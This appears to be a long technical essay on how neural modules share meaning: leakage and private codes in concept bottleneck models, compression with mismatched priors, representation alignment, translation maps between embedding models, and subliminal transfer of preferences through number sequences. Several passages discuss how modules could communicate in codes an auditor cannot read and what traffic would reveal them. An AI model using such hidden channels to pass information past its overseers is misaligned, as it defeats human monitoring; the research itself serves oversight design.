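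Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran an experiment that helps separate the two. Their models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, using concepts such as the shape of the head. When automated tools had chosen or labelled the concepts, replacing a model's concept values with the true ones made the model less accurate. For the standard bottleneck model with machine-labelled concepts, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%.

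They then replaced the values with the model's own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. If the networks had been using the rounded values as a private code, accuracy should have held up. It fell by about as much as it had with the true values, so the reader had been relying on the fractions. Part of the fall may be harmless, since a value of 0.55 also reflects the encoder's uncertainty about the concept, which rounding removes too. For the concepts that determine the robot's type, true values helped the models more than their own rounded answers did, and raised the standard model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

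Extra bits can carry information that a reader cannot reliably interpret because it has not learned what they stand for. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. The training data covered only six of ten foot shapes, and no concept recorded the general distinction between pointy and flat feet. A simple classifier trained on the vectors for robots with the four new shapes could recover that distinction 99% of the time, so the vectors contained the missing information. But a classifier trained on the six familiar shapes was right on the new ones only 30% to 90% of the time.

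Makonnen and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Mahinpei and others that some leakage remains even when the concepts are strictly 0 or 1. A private meaning could explain this. If an encoder wrongly reports black wings mostly for one species, a reader trained on its outputs can learn to treat that error as a sign of the species. The rounded values have enough capacity for such codes, since 22 yes-or-no concepts can carry up to 22 bits (more than 4 million combinations), and identifying one of 200 bird species takes only 7.6 bits.

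Concept bottleneck models show that joint training uses spare capacity in a labelled channel. They are only indirect evidence about codes that rely on side information, because the receiver usually has nothing except the concept values. The direct evidence that training can give one label several meanings, and leave the receiver to tell them apart by context, still comes from the small compression networks.

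### Training the reader on true concepts

Independent training prevents the reader from learning a private code, provided that the concepts are strictly 0 or 1. The reader learns only from values that people recorded, so it can learn only what "black wings" meant as the annotators used it. The encoder gets no error signal from the answer, so training does not push it to distort its outputs. It may still make mistakes that happen to reveal the species, but the reader was not trained on them. In the tests by Parisini and colleagues, models trained this way had leakage scores close to zero on every data set.

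Rounding the values removes the extra bits, and training the networks separately prevents them from developing new shared meanings for the bits that remain. If a designer rounds the values but trains the networks jointly, they can still develop a private code.

Skirzyński and colleagues mention a newer design in which a language model answers fixed questions about an input and a rule written by the developer turns the answers into a decision. Because the rule is fixed, it cannot learn a private code. A reader that starts as a large pretrained model is less certain to avoid one, because it may already share associations with the encoder before either trains on the task.

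The loss in accuracy depends on how completely the concepts describe the task. When they determine the answer, a reader trained on true concepts can be almost perfect. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, such a reader's accuracy fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%, depending on the data set. These figures are for an encoder that makes no mistakes. In use, the reader also receives the encoder's errors, which it has not learned to discount because its training included none.

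*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports a starker difference in identifying bird species with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. An independently trained model was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a hybrid model whose reader also receives 500 unlabelled values from the encoder. The two models predicted the 22 concepts about equally well.

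### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Annotators rarely record every concept that a task depends on, so even perfect labels omit some of the information needed for the answer. A model without leakage cannot use that information and will be less accurate. Its explanations will also be incomplete, because the labelled concepts only partly determine the answer.

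The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The additional part of the message must supply roughly what the concepts lack, and information about each concept must stay in the component that people can overwrite. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

The training loss includes a term for the error in the answer after every concept value is replaced with the true one. This term trains the reader to give the right answer when a person corrects the concepts, even though it can also use the unlabelled values. As the weight on this term grows without limit, the method approaches independent training.

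The hybrid model with 73.3% accuracy was trained with this extra term, and correcting its concepts improved its answers further. Its reader also relied on much the same concepts as the independent model's reader. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two readers, and an average of 4.31 matched. The average was 4.45 for two independent models trained with different random seeds, and 2.01 for the independent model and a hybrid trained without the extra term.

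Training can create labelled components in a network that had none. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary image classifier with no loss for concept accuracy, but overwrote chosen neurons with true concept values during training. Afterwards, given one bird with a concept and one without it, the matching neuron was more active for the bird with the concept about 81% of the time. An error signal passed between two modules can therefore move their code towards or away from human meanings, depending on what the module that reads the code has to respond to during training.

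The defence refutes the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct, but it is weaker when the bottleneck is meant to let people inspect everything one module sends to another. The hybrid's 500 unlabelled values could carry 8,000 bits at 16 bits each, and an inspector who reads only the 22 concepts would miss all of them. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, and treats this as a general problem with neural networks that the paper does not try to solve. A designer who needs a fully readable channel has to annotate more concepts or accept the lower accuracy.

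## The cost when the shared knowledge does not quite match

Two modules that started as copies but then trained on different tasks will probably assign different probabilities to some goals. Even a small difference can make the receiver misread most messages in a compressed code. Suppose the household robot's planning module chooses to recharge with probability 1/2, to sweep with probability 1/4, and to fetch the post or wait with probability 1/8 each, while the receiving module assigns probability 0.40 to sweeping, 0.30 to recharging and 0.15 to each of the other two. If each module builds the shortest code for its own prior, the planner uses 0 for recharging and 10 for sweeping, but the receiver reads 0 as sweeping and 10 as recharging. The receiver then does the wrong errand three times out of four.

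*Compression without a common prior* (Juba, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) presents a code that cannot fail in this way as long as the disagreement is bounded.

### A code that tolerates disagreement

Call the sender's prior P and the receiver's prior Q. They are α-close if, for every message m,

P(m) ≤ αQ(m) and Q(m) ≤ αP(m).

In the robot example, the largest ratio between the two modules' probabilities is for recharging, 0.50 to 0.30, so α is 5/3. The sender has access to its own prior and α, but not Q. The condition applies to every goal, however rare, so no α is large enough if one module assigns zero probability to a goal and the other does not.

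In a simple form of the scheme, the modules share a random string for every goal in the catalogue, and communication takes three steps.

1. The sender lists the plausible rivals of its goal m, meaning all other goals whose probability under P is at least P(m)/α².
2. It transmits the shortest prefix of m's string that matches none of the rivals' strings.
3. The receiver finds every goal whose string starts with that prefix and picks the one that is most probable under Q.

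Any goal m′ that still matches has P(m′) < P(m)/α², and so

Q(m) ≥ P(m)/α > αP(m′) ≥ Q(m′).

The receiver therefore always ranks the right goal first, whichever α-close prior it has.

Suppose the robot's strings begin with 00 for recharging, 01 for fetching the post, 10 for sweeping and 11 for waiting. Since α² is about 2.8, a rival to recharging needs a probability of at least 0.18, and only sweeping qualifies. The planner can send the single bit 0. This matches both recharging and fetching the post, but the receiver considers recharging twice as likely and picks it. Sweeping has all three other errands as rivals, so the planner has to send 10. (The receiver must also be able to tell where a message ends, which these counts leave out.)

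A goal has fewer than α²/P(m) rivals, because each has probability at least P(m)/α² and the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional bit halves the chance that a given rival still matches. On average, the sender therefore needs at most two bits more than log₂(α²/P(m)). Averaging over all goals gives the bound that Juba and colleagues prove,

H(P) + 2 log₂ α + 2.

The modules don't need much shared randomness to generate the strings. In a second version, they compute the strings with a hash function that depends on two random numbers. For a catalogue of 2²⁰ goals, each random number and each message is at most 22 bits long.

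### When a plain index is shorter

Suppose the sender's prior over the 2²⁰ goals has an entropy of 4 bits but gives every goal some probability. The guarantee is then 6 + 2 log₂ α bits, which reaches 20 bits, the length of a plain index, when α is 128. For larger α, the modules do better to ignore their priors and use the plain index.

A cheaper version tolerates occasional errors. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, have the sender transmit the first log₂(α/(εP(m))) bits of the goal's string, rounded up, where ε is the acceptable failure rate. The average length is at most

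H(P) + log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1.

| α | Guaranteed average, no failures | Guaranteed average, 1% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 bits | 12.6 bits |
| 8 | 12 bits | 14.6 bits |
| 32 | 16 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 128 | 20 bits | 18.6 bits |
| 512 | 24 bits | 20.6 bits |

Tolerating errors is worthwhile only when α exceeds about 50. It does relax the condition on the priors, because the receiver may overestimate a goal's probability by any factor but must not underestimate it by more than a factor of α. It also saves the sender a search, because the sender needs only the probability of its own goal. To rule out errors, the sender would have to check every rival goal, and a goal with probability 1/16 can have up to 262,000 rivals when α is 128. The receiver has to search whether or not errors are tolerated, which is feasible for a list of a million goals but not for all possible English instructions.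 Braverman and Juba consider the computation prohibitive at present.

Small differences between two modules can produce an α as large as 128, because they multiply across tokens. If a goal is a text of 51 tokens, and one language model gives each token a probability 10% higher than the other does, the models' probabilities for the whole text differ by a factor of 129. α also depends on the goal in the catalogue on which the modules disagree most, so two modules that agree closely about common goals can have a large α because of a rare one.

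The sender may not know α either. Juba and colleagues suggest that the sender start with a small value and retry with a larger one if a checksum shows that the receiver decoded the wrong message. This requires a return channel, but it keeps messages short when the priors are close.

### Tolerance also helps an auditor

Juba and colleagues compare α to the breadth of a writer's intended audience, since a writer can leave more unsaid for specialists than for the general public. In the version without failures, anyone who has the shared strings and whose prior is within a factor α of the sender's will decode every message correctly, including an auditor. A designer could therefore choose α to suit the auditors instead of the receiving module. Each doubling of α adds 2 bits to the guaranteed length, so allowing for an auditor whose prior is off by a factor of up to 8 adds 6 bits.

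Juba and colleagues prove that if each message has only one meaning, whatever the prior, at least one goal needs nearly as many bits as the full index, even when the sender was certain of that goal in advance. A channel much narrower than 20 bits must therefore use the same label for more than one goal, as binning does.

### Why relative entropy gives too low a figure

Modules can confuse goals even when the relative entropy between their priors is small. Relative entropy is the same measure that earlier gave the number of bits needed to choose among acceptable goals. In the robot example, D(P‖Q) is only 0.13 bits, but the modules with separate codes confused two of the four errands.

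The formula H(P) + D(P‖Q) applies when both modules use a code built for Q but the goals actually follow P. The messages are longer than necessary, but as Canonne and colleagues point out, the receiver still decodes them all correctly. This requires the sender to know Q exactly. Braverman and Juba add that relative entropy is also roughly the right penalty if the receiver can reply, because the sender can then transmit a few bits at a time until the receiver signals it to stop. If the receiver cannot reply, the sender must choose a message that works for every prior within a factor α of its own.

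Braverman and Juba construct a case that shows how much a mismatch in priors matters. With their formulas and a catalogue of 2²⁰ + 1 goals, the sender gives one goal a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly, for an entropy of about 2.5 bits. The receiver gives 1,025 goals, including that one, a probability of about 1 in 3,240 each, and spreads the remaining 68% over the others. These priors are α-close for α of about 3,240, and H(P) + D(P‖Q) is about 12.5 bits.

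A code that never fails needs more bits than that. As with the earlier shortlists, any two goals might both be among the 1,025, so all million goals need different labels, which average at least 18 bits. If a 1% failure rate is acceptable, the receiver's 1,025 goals can be treated as an ordinary shortlist, and a 17-bit hash is enough.

In general, Braverman and Juba show that for large α, every code without failures has some pair of priors for which it needs at least

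2 log₂ α − 3 log₂ log₂ α − O(1)

bits more than the best code for a shared prior. The scheme of Juba and colleagues is therefore close to optimal when the mismatch is large. The lower bound says little about small ones. At α = 128 its first two terms come to less than 6 bits, compared with the 14 that the scheme adds.

A mismatch also adds fewer bits per message when the modules exchange many goals. In Braverman and Juba's difficult case, the first message usually reveals the sender's favourite, and later messages need only a constant number of bits on average. In *Compression in a Distributed Setting*, Ghazi, Haramaty and colleagues study a large group of players who each learn from different samples of the same unknown distribution, somewhat like modules trained on different parts of one data set. If the players kept using a code for their initial prior, the average message would need extra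 bits equal to the full relative entropy between the true distribution and that prior. By learning as they communicate, they eventually reduce the average message length to the order of the entropy plus the logarithm of that relative entropy, with a further term for the error rate.

### When the shared string is noisy

These codes still rely on identical random strings. Haramaty and Sudan (2012) question this in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* because a real dictionary is probably not independent of its users' beliefs. The same concern applies to trained weights. A random string makes failure unlikely for every pair of priors, whereas a fixed string may work for most pairs and fail for others.

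Haramaty and Sudan therefore looked for fixed codes. Their best error-free code takes on the order of H(P) + log α + log log N bits for N possible messages. They could not determine whether the last term is necessary, even in a simple case. Suppose two people have ranked the same N films, and no film's positions in the two rankings differ by more than two. One wants to tell the other her favourite, which must be among the other's top three. A constant number of bits is enough if they share a random string, but nobody had shown whether the number has to grow with N if they don't.

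Canonne and colleagues consider a case in between, where each module has a copy of the random string but some of the bits differ. For compression, this only multiplies the cost by a constant. If a fraction μ of the bits differ, the average length is at most slightly more than

(H(P) + 2 log₂ α + c) / (1 − h(μ)),

where h(μ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability μ, and c depends on the noise and the acceptable failure rate. For μ = 10%, h(μ) is 0.47 and the multiplier is 1.9.

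The receiver now accepts any goal whose string differs from the message in roughly 10% of its bits, and chooses the most probable of them. An unrelated string of j bits comes that close with probability about 2^(−0.53j), compared with 2^(−j) for an exact match. Each transmitted bit therefore rules out fewer rival goals, so the message has to be nearly twice as long.

For short messages, the constant c can matter more than the multiplier. In the earlier example, an 11-bit hash picked out one of 16 candidates with a 1% failure rate. If 10% of the shared bits differ and the receiver picks the closest candidate, we calculate that the hash needs about 25 bits for the same failure rate. That is longer than the plain index, which takes 20 bits.

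The modules might instead first try to agree on a clean random string, a task that Canonne and colleagues call agreement distillation. They can use syndrome coding to correct the receiver's copy, which for long strings takes about h(μ) bits of communication per agreed bit, or 0.47 at 10% noise. Canonne and colleagues prove that with any method, the communication must grow in proportion to the number of random bits the modules agree on. Without communication, the chance of agreement falls exponentially with that number. In the running example, specifying a hash function took about 17 bits. Agreeing on those would take about 8 bits even at the long-string rate, and the hash itself adds between 11 and 12, for a total of about 20, which is again no better than the index.

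Noise can do more damage in tasks other than compression. Ghazi, Kamath and Sudan (2015), in *Communication Complexity of Permutation-Invariant Functions*, summarize the general result. If a task on n-bit inputs takes k bits with identical strings, it takes at most

min{O(2^k), k + O(log n)}

bits with noisy ones. The second option follows from Newman's theorem, since a sender can always generate random bits of its own and transmit the few it needs.

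For some tasks, noise in the shared random strings does increase the number of bits needed exponentially. Suppose each module has a long list of yes-or-no features, and one in every q of the sender's features is a yes. The receiver has to find out whether it also has a yes for at least 90% of these or for fewer than 60%. With identical strings, the modules go through the list in the same random order. The sender transmits the position of its first yes, and the receiver checks its own entry there. A few rounds of about log₂ q bits each settle the question. With noisy strings the two orders differ, so the receiver would check the wrong feature. Canonne and colleagues prove that the task then takes on the order of √q bits, which for large q is exponentially more than log₂ q.

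In practice, the modules can limit the extra communication by sending fresh random bits. For the 65,536-bit directions of the running example, log₂ n is 16, so noise adds tens of bits at most unless the hidden constant is large. Some tasks need fewer extra bits. An equality test, for example, still takes a constant number of bits. Ghazi, Kamath and Sudan found that communication grows only polynomially, plus a term of order log log n, for tasks that have an answer for every input and do not depend on the order of the positions.

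Modules that both keep the original seed avoid the problem entirely.

### Disagreement about the task

Modules can also have different rules for computing the answer that the message is meant to help find. *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* (Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues, 2015) studies a case where the sender observes x, the receiver observes y, and the receiver needs the yes-or-no answer g(x,y). For example, a robot arm might need to know whether a planned movement is safe, which depends on what both modules have observed. The sender does not know g exactly, but has a rule f that gives the same answer in all but a fraction δ of cases.

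If either rule needs only k bits when both modules know it, Ghazi and colleagues show that on the order of

k(1 + I)

bits are enough despite the disagreement, where I is the mutual information between x and y. The error rate rises by 2δ plus a margin θ that the designer chooses.

When x and y are independent, the modules use a shared random string to generate examples of what the receiver might observe. The sender transmits its answer f(x,y) for each example. A k-bit message could lead the receiver to at most 2^k ways of answering. The receiver picks the one that best fits the sender's answers and applies it to its actual observation. Because the two modules' rules rarely disagree, few of the sender's answers will be misleading. A constant multiple of k examples is enough.

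When x and y are related, the examples have to resemble what the receiver would observe given x. Only the sender knows x, so agreeing on each example takes about I bits. The constants are also large. Even with independent observations, the formula contains a factor of 1/θ², which is 100 when the margin θ is 10 percentage points.

The dependence on I is surprising because, so far, mutual information has only reduced the number of bits needed. Ghazi and colleagues give an example in which it makes a short message useless. The sender has n random bits and the receiver has a nearly identical copy. The task is to determine whether the two copies differ in an odd number of places within a set T of positions. If both modules know T, the sender transmits the parity of its bits in T, and the receiver compares it with the parity of its own.

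Now suppose the sender's set, S, differs slightly from the receiver's set, T. In an example with n = 65,536, the two copies differ in about 114 positions, and S and T differ in up to 114. The copies seldom differ at a position where S and T also differ, so the two rules give the same answer at least 80% of the time. But the sender's one-bit message, the parity over S, includes or leaves out random bits that the receiver does not expect, so it is no more useful than a coin flip. Ghazi and colleagues prove that any method noticeably better than guessing needs on the order of √n bits (√n is 256 here), even if the modules can exchange many messages.

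The one-bit code works only if it exactly cancels almost everything the two observations have in common. *The Power of Shared Randomness in Uncertain Communication* (Ghazi and Sudan, 2017) extends the example to tasks that take k bits when both sides know the rule, and shows that these can need on the order of √(kI) bits when their rules differ, where I is the mutual information between the observations.

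Agreeing on a rule first does not solve the problem. Ghazi and colleagues construct rules that depend only on the receiver's observation, so the receiver needs no message. Even then, agreeing on a rule takes communication proportional to the number of possible observations. For a 20-bit observation, that is on the order of a million bits, whereas the receiver could send the observation itself in 20 bits.

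The different kinds of mismatch can also combine, and two separately trained modules could easily differ in their priors, random strings and tasks at once. Ghazi and Sudan show that a noisy shared string is enough to handle uncertainty about the rule when the observations are independent. If 10% of the shared bits differ, the bound rises by a factor of about 1.6. They leave open the case of related observations, and say that results in this area are often "brittle" when two parts of the context are imperfect at the same time.

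### The same names for the same goals

The results on mismatched priors assume that both modules use the same names for the same goals. Juba and colleagues state that sender and receiver both know the dictionary that links goals to strings. Canonne and colleagues allow spelling errors in the two copies of the dictionary, but each entry still refers to the same goal in both. Without this assumption, comparing P(m) with Q(m) is meaningless, because m may stand for sweeping in one module and waiting in the other.

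Two modules can have identical priors even when they use different names for the same goals. Suppose both consider all 2²⁰ goals equally likely but number them in unrelated orders. They assign the same probability to each number, so α is 1, but the receiver will almost always pick the wrong goal. Sending the plain index, the fallback when priors are too far apart, fails too.

Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, draw the same distinction for people. The economist Robert Aumann proved that agents with a common prior cannot agree to disagree. Economists already knew that this result fails when priors differ, and Halpern and Kets show that it also fails when agents with the same prior interpret the same information differently.

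If the receiver had all the right goals but in an unrelated order, sending it the sender's order would take log₂(2²⁰!) bits, which is about 19.5 million, or 2.4 megabytes. This is a small fraction of the 8.6 gigabytes in the full catalogue, and the modules would need to send the order only once. But it is as much data as nearly a million 20-bit messages, so it could not go unnoticed on a channel with a strict limit on total traffic.

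Modules can also work out names by trial and error if they get feedback. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) builds on earlier results about two parties with no common language. The party with the goal can still achieve it if it can sense its own progress and the other party is helpful. For example, a planning module could try different labels and watch what a robot arm does. Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues describe such solutions as much slower than those that start from some common ground.

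Joint training supplies this kind of feedback, so the small compression networks needed no names agreed in advance. Modules that communicate in English probably also avoid a complete mismatch, because they learned from text that used the same words. Independently trained modules that exchange activations or arbitrary symbols have neither advantage. A short pointer between them works only if training happened to arrange their goals the same way, or if someone supplies a translation map.

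## Independently trained modules: how much they still share

Nothing makes two networks use the same internal coordinates if they start from different random weights and train separately. The direction that stands for sweeping in one network may mean nothing in the other, though both might still place sweeping close to dusting and far from fetching the post. If the two arrangements match well enough, someone could line up the goals of one network with those of the other without any labels, just as one can match two unlabelled maps of the same coastline by its shape.

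### Do separately trained networks arrange things alike?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even when one network processes images and another processes text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. A typical test gives pictures to one network and their captions to another, then compares which items each network represents as similar.

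The comparison can be global or local. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure. Each network yields a table of similarities between every pair of inputs, and CKA scores the match between the two tables from 0 to 1. Nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each of n inputs, researchers list the k inputs closest to it in network A and in network B, and average the share that appears on both lists:

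overlap = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that network size alone can inflate such scores. If the activations of two networks are unrelated random noise in d dimensions, their CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d) instead of zero. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, however wide the networks are, which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers often compare every pair of layers from the two networks and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score.

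Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the pairs, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and recalculating the score each time. This gives a threshold c that scores for unrelated networks rarely exceed. A raw score s becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c. With a threshold of 0.8, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. After this calibration, the global measures largely stopped rising with model size. Neighbour overlap still showed significant agreement, though the distances between neighbours did not converge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust raw CKA, reporting higher scores for randomly initialized models than for trained ones.

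Two later papers dispute the conclusion that only local structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison changed two things at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. It therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances, the overlap between the two networks' minimum spanning trees (the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs). This overlap also grew with model capability, even after calibration.

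Agreement weakened when You and colleagues required the links to have similar lengths as well. They gave each shared link, with normalized lengths a and b, the weight

exp(−|log a − log b|/τ),

where a smaller τ is stricter. At their moderate setting, τ = 0.01, a link whose lengths differ by 1% counts for 0.37, and one whose lengths differ by 10% counts for almost nothing. This is good evidence against nearly exact agreement on distances, but a translation between modules might get by with much less.

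Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, criticize both sides. In the image and text models they studied, about 88% of the shared tree links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap mostly repeats the local measure. They also found that calibration can remove a global trend. When the score is a maximum over layers, its chance level grows with the effective dimension of the activations, so the correction can penalize some models more than others. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues calibrated a single layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its original direction. Whether global structure converges is therefore still an open question.

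The dispute is about whether agreement grows with model size. How well a pointer works between two particular modules depends on how much those two agree, and a designer with access to both can measure that directly.

### What a pointer needs from the arrangement

If all distances were the same in two modules' internal spaces, a single rotation would turn one space into the other. That rotation would work for every goal, including goals not used to find it.

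Agreement about which inputs are neighbours helps less. If two modules already had common names for some goals, the sender could name the one nearest to its own goal, and the receiver could search around that named goal in its own space. How precisely this locates the goal depends on how fine-grained the agreement about neighbours is. Shi and colleagues discuss a finding by Koepke and colleagues that neighbour overlap collapses on larger test sets if k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, stays fixed. The ten nearest of a million inputs lie much closer together than the ten nearest of a thousand, so a fixed k makes the test stricter as the set grows. Shi and colleagues found that overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the set.

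Suppose the modules in the running example agree on which 1% of the catalogue lies near each landmark, but on nothing finer. Naming one of 100 such neighbourhoods takes 7 bits and leaves the receiver with about 10,500 possible goals. Picking one of those would take another 13.4 bits, for which the modules have no common labels. Context could make up for this. If the receiver's shortlist has 16 goals scattered at random through the catalogue, the chance that any wrong one falls in the right neighbourhood is about 14%, roughly what a 7-bit hash would give. But a real context would probably leave goals that resemble one another, which a rough pointer cannot distinguish.

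If the modules had the same spanning tree, one could send the other exact directions to a goal, such as "from sweeping, take the second link, then the first". But if any link along the path differed between their trees, the receiver would end up at the wrong goal. If each link had an independent 90% chance of being shared, a ten-link path would lead to the right goal only 35% of the time.

These studies also start from paired inputs, so the researchers already know which item in one network corresponds to which in the other. Even when two modules arrange items similarly, someone still has to find that correspondence.

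### Translation maps

A translation map converts one model's vectors into another's. Fitting one is a standard supervised problem when each text has a vector from both models, and Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, describes this case as easy. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, fitted translation maps without such paired vectors. They worked with text embedding models, which turn each passage into a single vector and give passages with similar meanings nearby vectors. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a set of vectors from each model, made from different texts.

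To translate a vector x, vec2vec passes it through an input adapter A₁ for the first model, a shared network T, and an output adapter B₂ for the second:

F(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))).

The training combines four requirements.

- Translated vectors should look genuine to a discriminator, a network that learns to tell them from the second model's real ones. Further discriminators do the same in the shared middle space.
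- A vector that enters the middle space and returns to its own model should come back almost unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back again should also return to where it started.
- Two vectors should be about as similar after translation as before.

For one pair of models, vec2vec found the right match 91% of the time. Leaving out the round trip, the similarity requirement or the discriminators in the middle space reduced that to zero.

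To measure accuracy, Jha and colleagues translated a text's vector into the other model's space and checked whether the closest of up to 8,192 real vectors there belonged to the same text. Three of the models have the same backbone, the pretrained network BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly on ordinary text without translation. The table covers the pairs with different backbones, for which untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

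| Test texts | Candidates | Correct match |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, to or from CLIP, a model also trained on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The BERT models fit the earlier argument about copies. Models trained from the same starting network can keep the same internal coordinates, so a developer who adapts one base model for two roles may not need a map between them.

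A map can produce vectors close to the true ones and still fail to identify the right item, as happened with the medical records. For one pair of models, the cosine similarity between translated and true vectors (1 means the same direction) was 0.83 on Wikipedia text and 0.82 on medical records, but the share of correct matches fell from 84% on Wikipedia to 1% on the records. This is probably because medical records resemble one another, so many wrong vectors lie near the right one. A catalogue of goals could have the same problem. A map might easily separate cleaning from cooking but confuse two instructions for deleting files that differ only in which files they cover.

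Dar found that the map can be much simpler than vec2vec's networks. His method groups each model's vectors into clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another. It then fits a nearly rigid rotation and refines it by repeatedly matching neighbours. With 60,000 samples instead of 2 million, this linear map was at least as accurate as vec2vec and ran on an ordinary processor. A rotation preserves distances, so its success suggests that these text models share much of their global geometry, however the dispute over image and text models is resolved.

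Still, an embedding model learns specifically to place similar texts together, and its vectors describe texts. These experiments have not shown that a map fitted this way would carry a goal from the middle of one agent's network into another's and produce the same behaviour.

### A large cost paid once

A map can shorten messages if a developer runs the whole catalogue through it beforehand and renumbers the receiver's entries to match the sender's. A 20-bit index then works as it does between copies, and context can shorten it further. Without the renumbering, a sender that translated its direction and transmitted the result would still use 65,536 bits.

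The renumbering has to be accurate, because a map that mismatched 5% of the catalogue would give about 52,000 goals the wrong number. Repeating a message would not help, since the same goals would fail every time. Each match is also harder than in Jha and colleagues' tests, because the running example's catalogue is 128 times as large as their largest set of candidates.

In the running example, a linear map is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it takes 268 million bits, as much data as 13.4 million 20-bit messages. If someone already knew which goals corresponded, sending the order of the catalogue would take only 19.5 million bits, but the map also covers goals outside the catalogue.

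Finding the map takes even more data. Vec2vec normally trains on a million vectors from each model. Jha and colleagues tried smaller samples from one model while keeping a million from the other. They got 92% of matches correct with 500,000 vectors, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000. Even 50,000 vectors, each with 768 16-bit numbers, come to 614 million bits. A channel that carries 20 bits per use would need almost 31 million uses to send them.

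Two modules could therefore hardly build such a map over a narrow channel without an auditor noticing the traffic. But a developer can build it outside the channel, where the channel's bandwidth is irrelevant. Vec2vec needs only stored vectors from the unknown model, not access to the model itself. To prevent a map between two modules, a designer would have to protect those vectors or scramble the representation.

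### Preferences hidden in number sequences

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass a trait to another model through unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning. It tests whether one network can decode traces left by another without any map between the two. A teacher model with a preference, such as one for owls, continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl. The sequences from models that prefer cats in Blank and colleagues' experiments work the same way.

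A person would see no connection between the numbers and owls. A student can acquire the teacher's preference for owls from them only if its own network connects those numbers with owls in roughly the way the teacher's does, so the student's starting network serves as the decoder.

Between copies of one model, whether a preference transfers depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 sequences from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that loved cats. A student that could adjust all its weights expressed a preference for cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student restricted to the smallest version of a common type of adapter. Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions favour simple changes to a network, and that acquiring a liking for cats is one such change. Students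 that could adjust all their weights also acquired the preference when trained on enough different sequences. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two networks share no decoder.

Skills, as well as preferences, can pass between copies. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters and then answered ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers did not.

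### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Blank and colleagues agreed, and attributed subliminal learning to a steering vector that the student gradually learns to imitate. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so a trace that fits one model's direction may not fit another's.

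They tested this explanation with OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They extracted each model's own steering vectors for ten animals and emotions, then measured whether adding a vector helped the model predict text written under the same trait. It reliably helped with the model's own text, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. Steering did help two versions of OLMo-3 predict each other's text. This is evidence that directions are specific to a model or closely related models. It is less direct than a test of subliminal learning, because the comparison between OLMo and Qwen did not train a student on the other model's output.

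In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on data from teachers built on a different model, and the teacher's preference transferred in every condition they tried. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model released in versions with different initial weights, different orders of training data, or both. Some released versions that were meant to differ in their initial weights turned out to share them, so the team trained replacements. They also used 1-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on different collections of text. Each teacher learned its preference from 50 statements such as "My favorite animal is the dog", and each student trained on 10,000 number sequences that its teacher generated.

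| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain among successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different text collection | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
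| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
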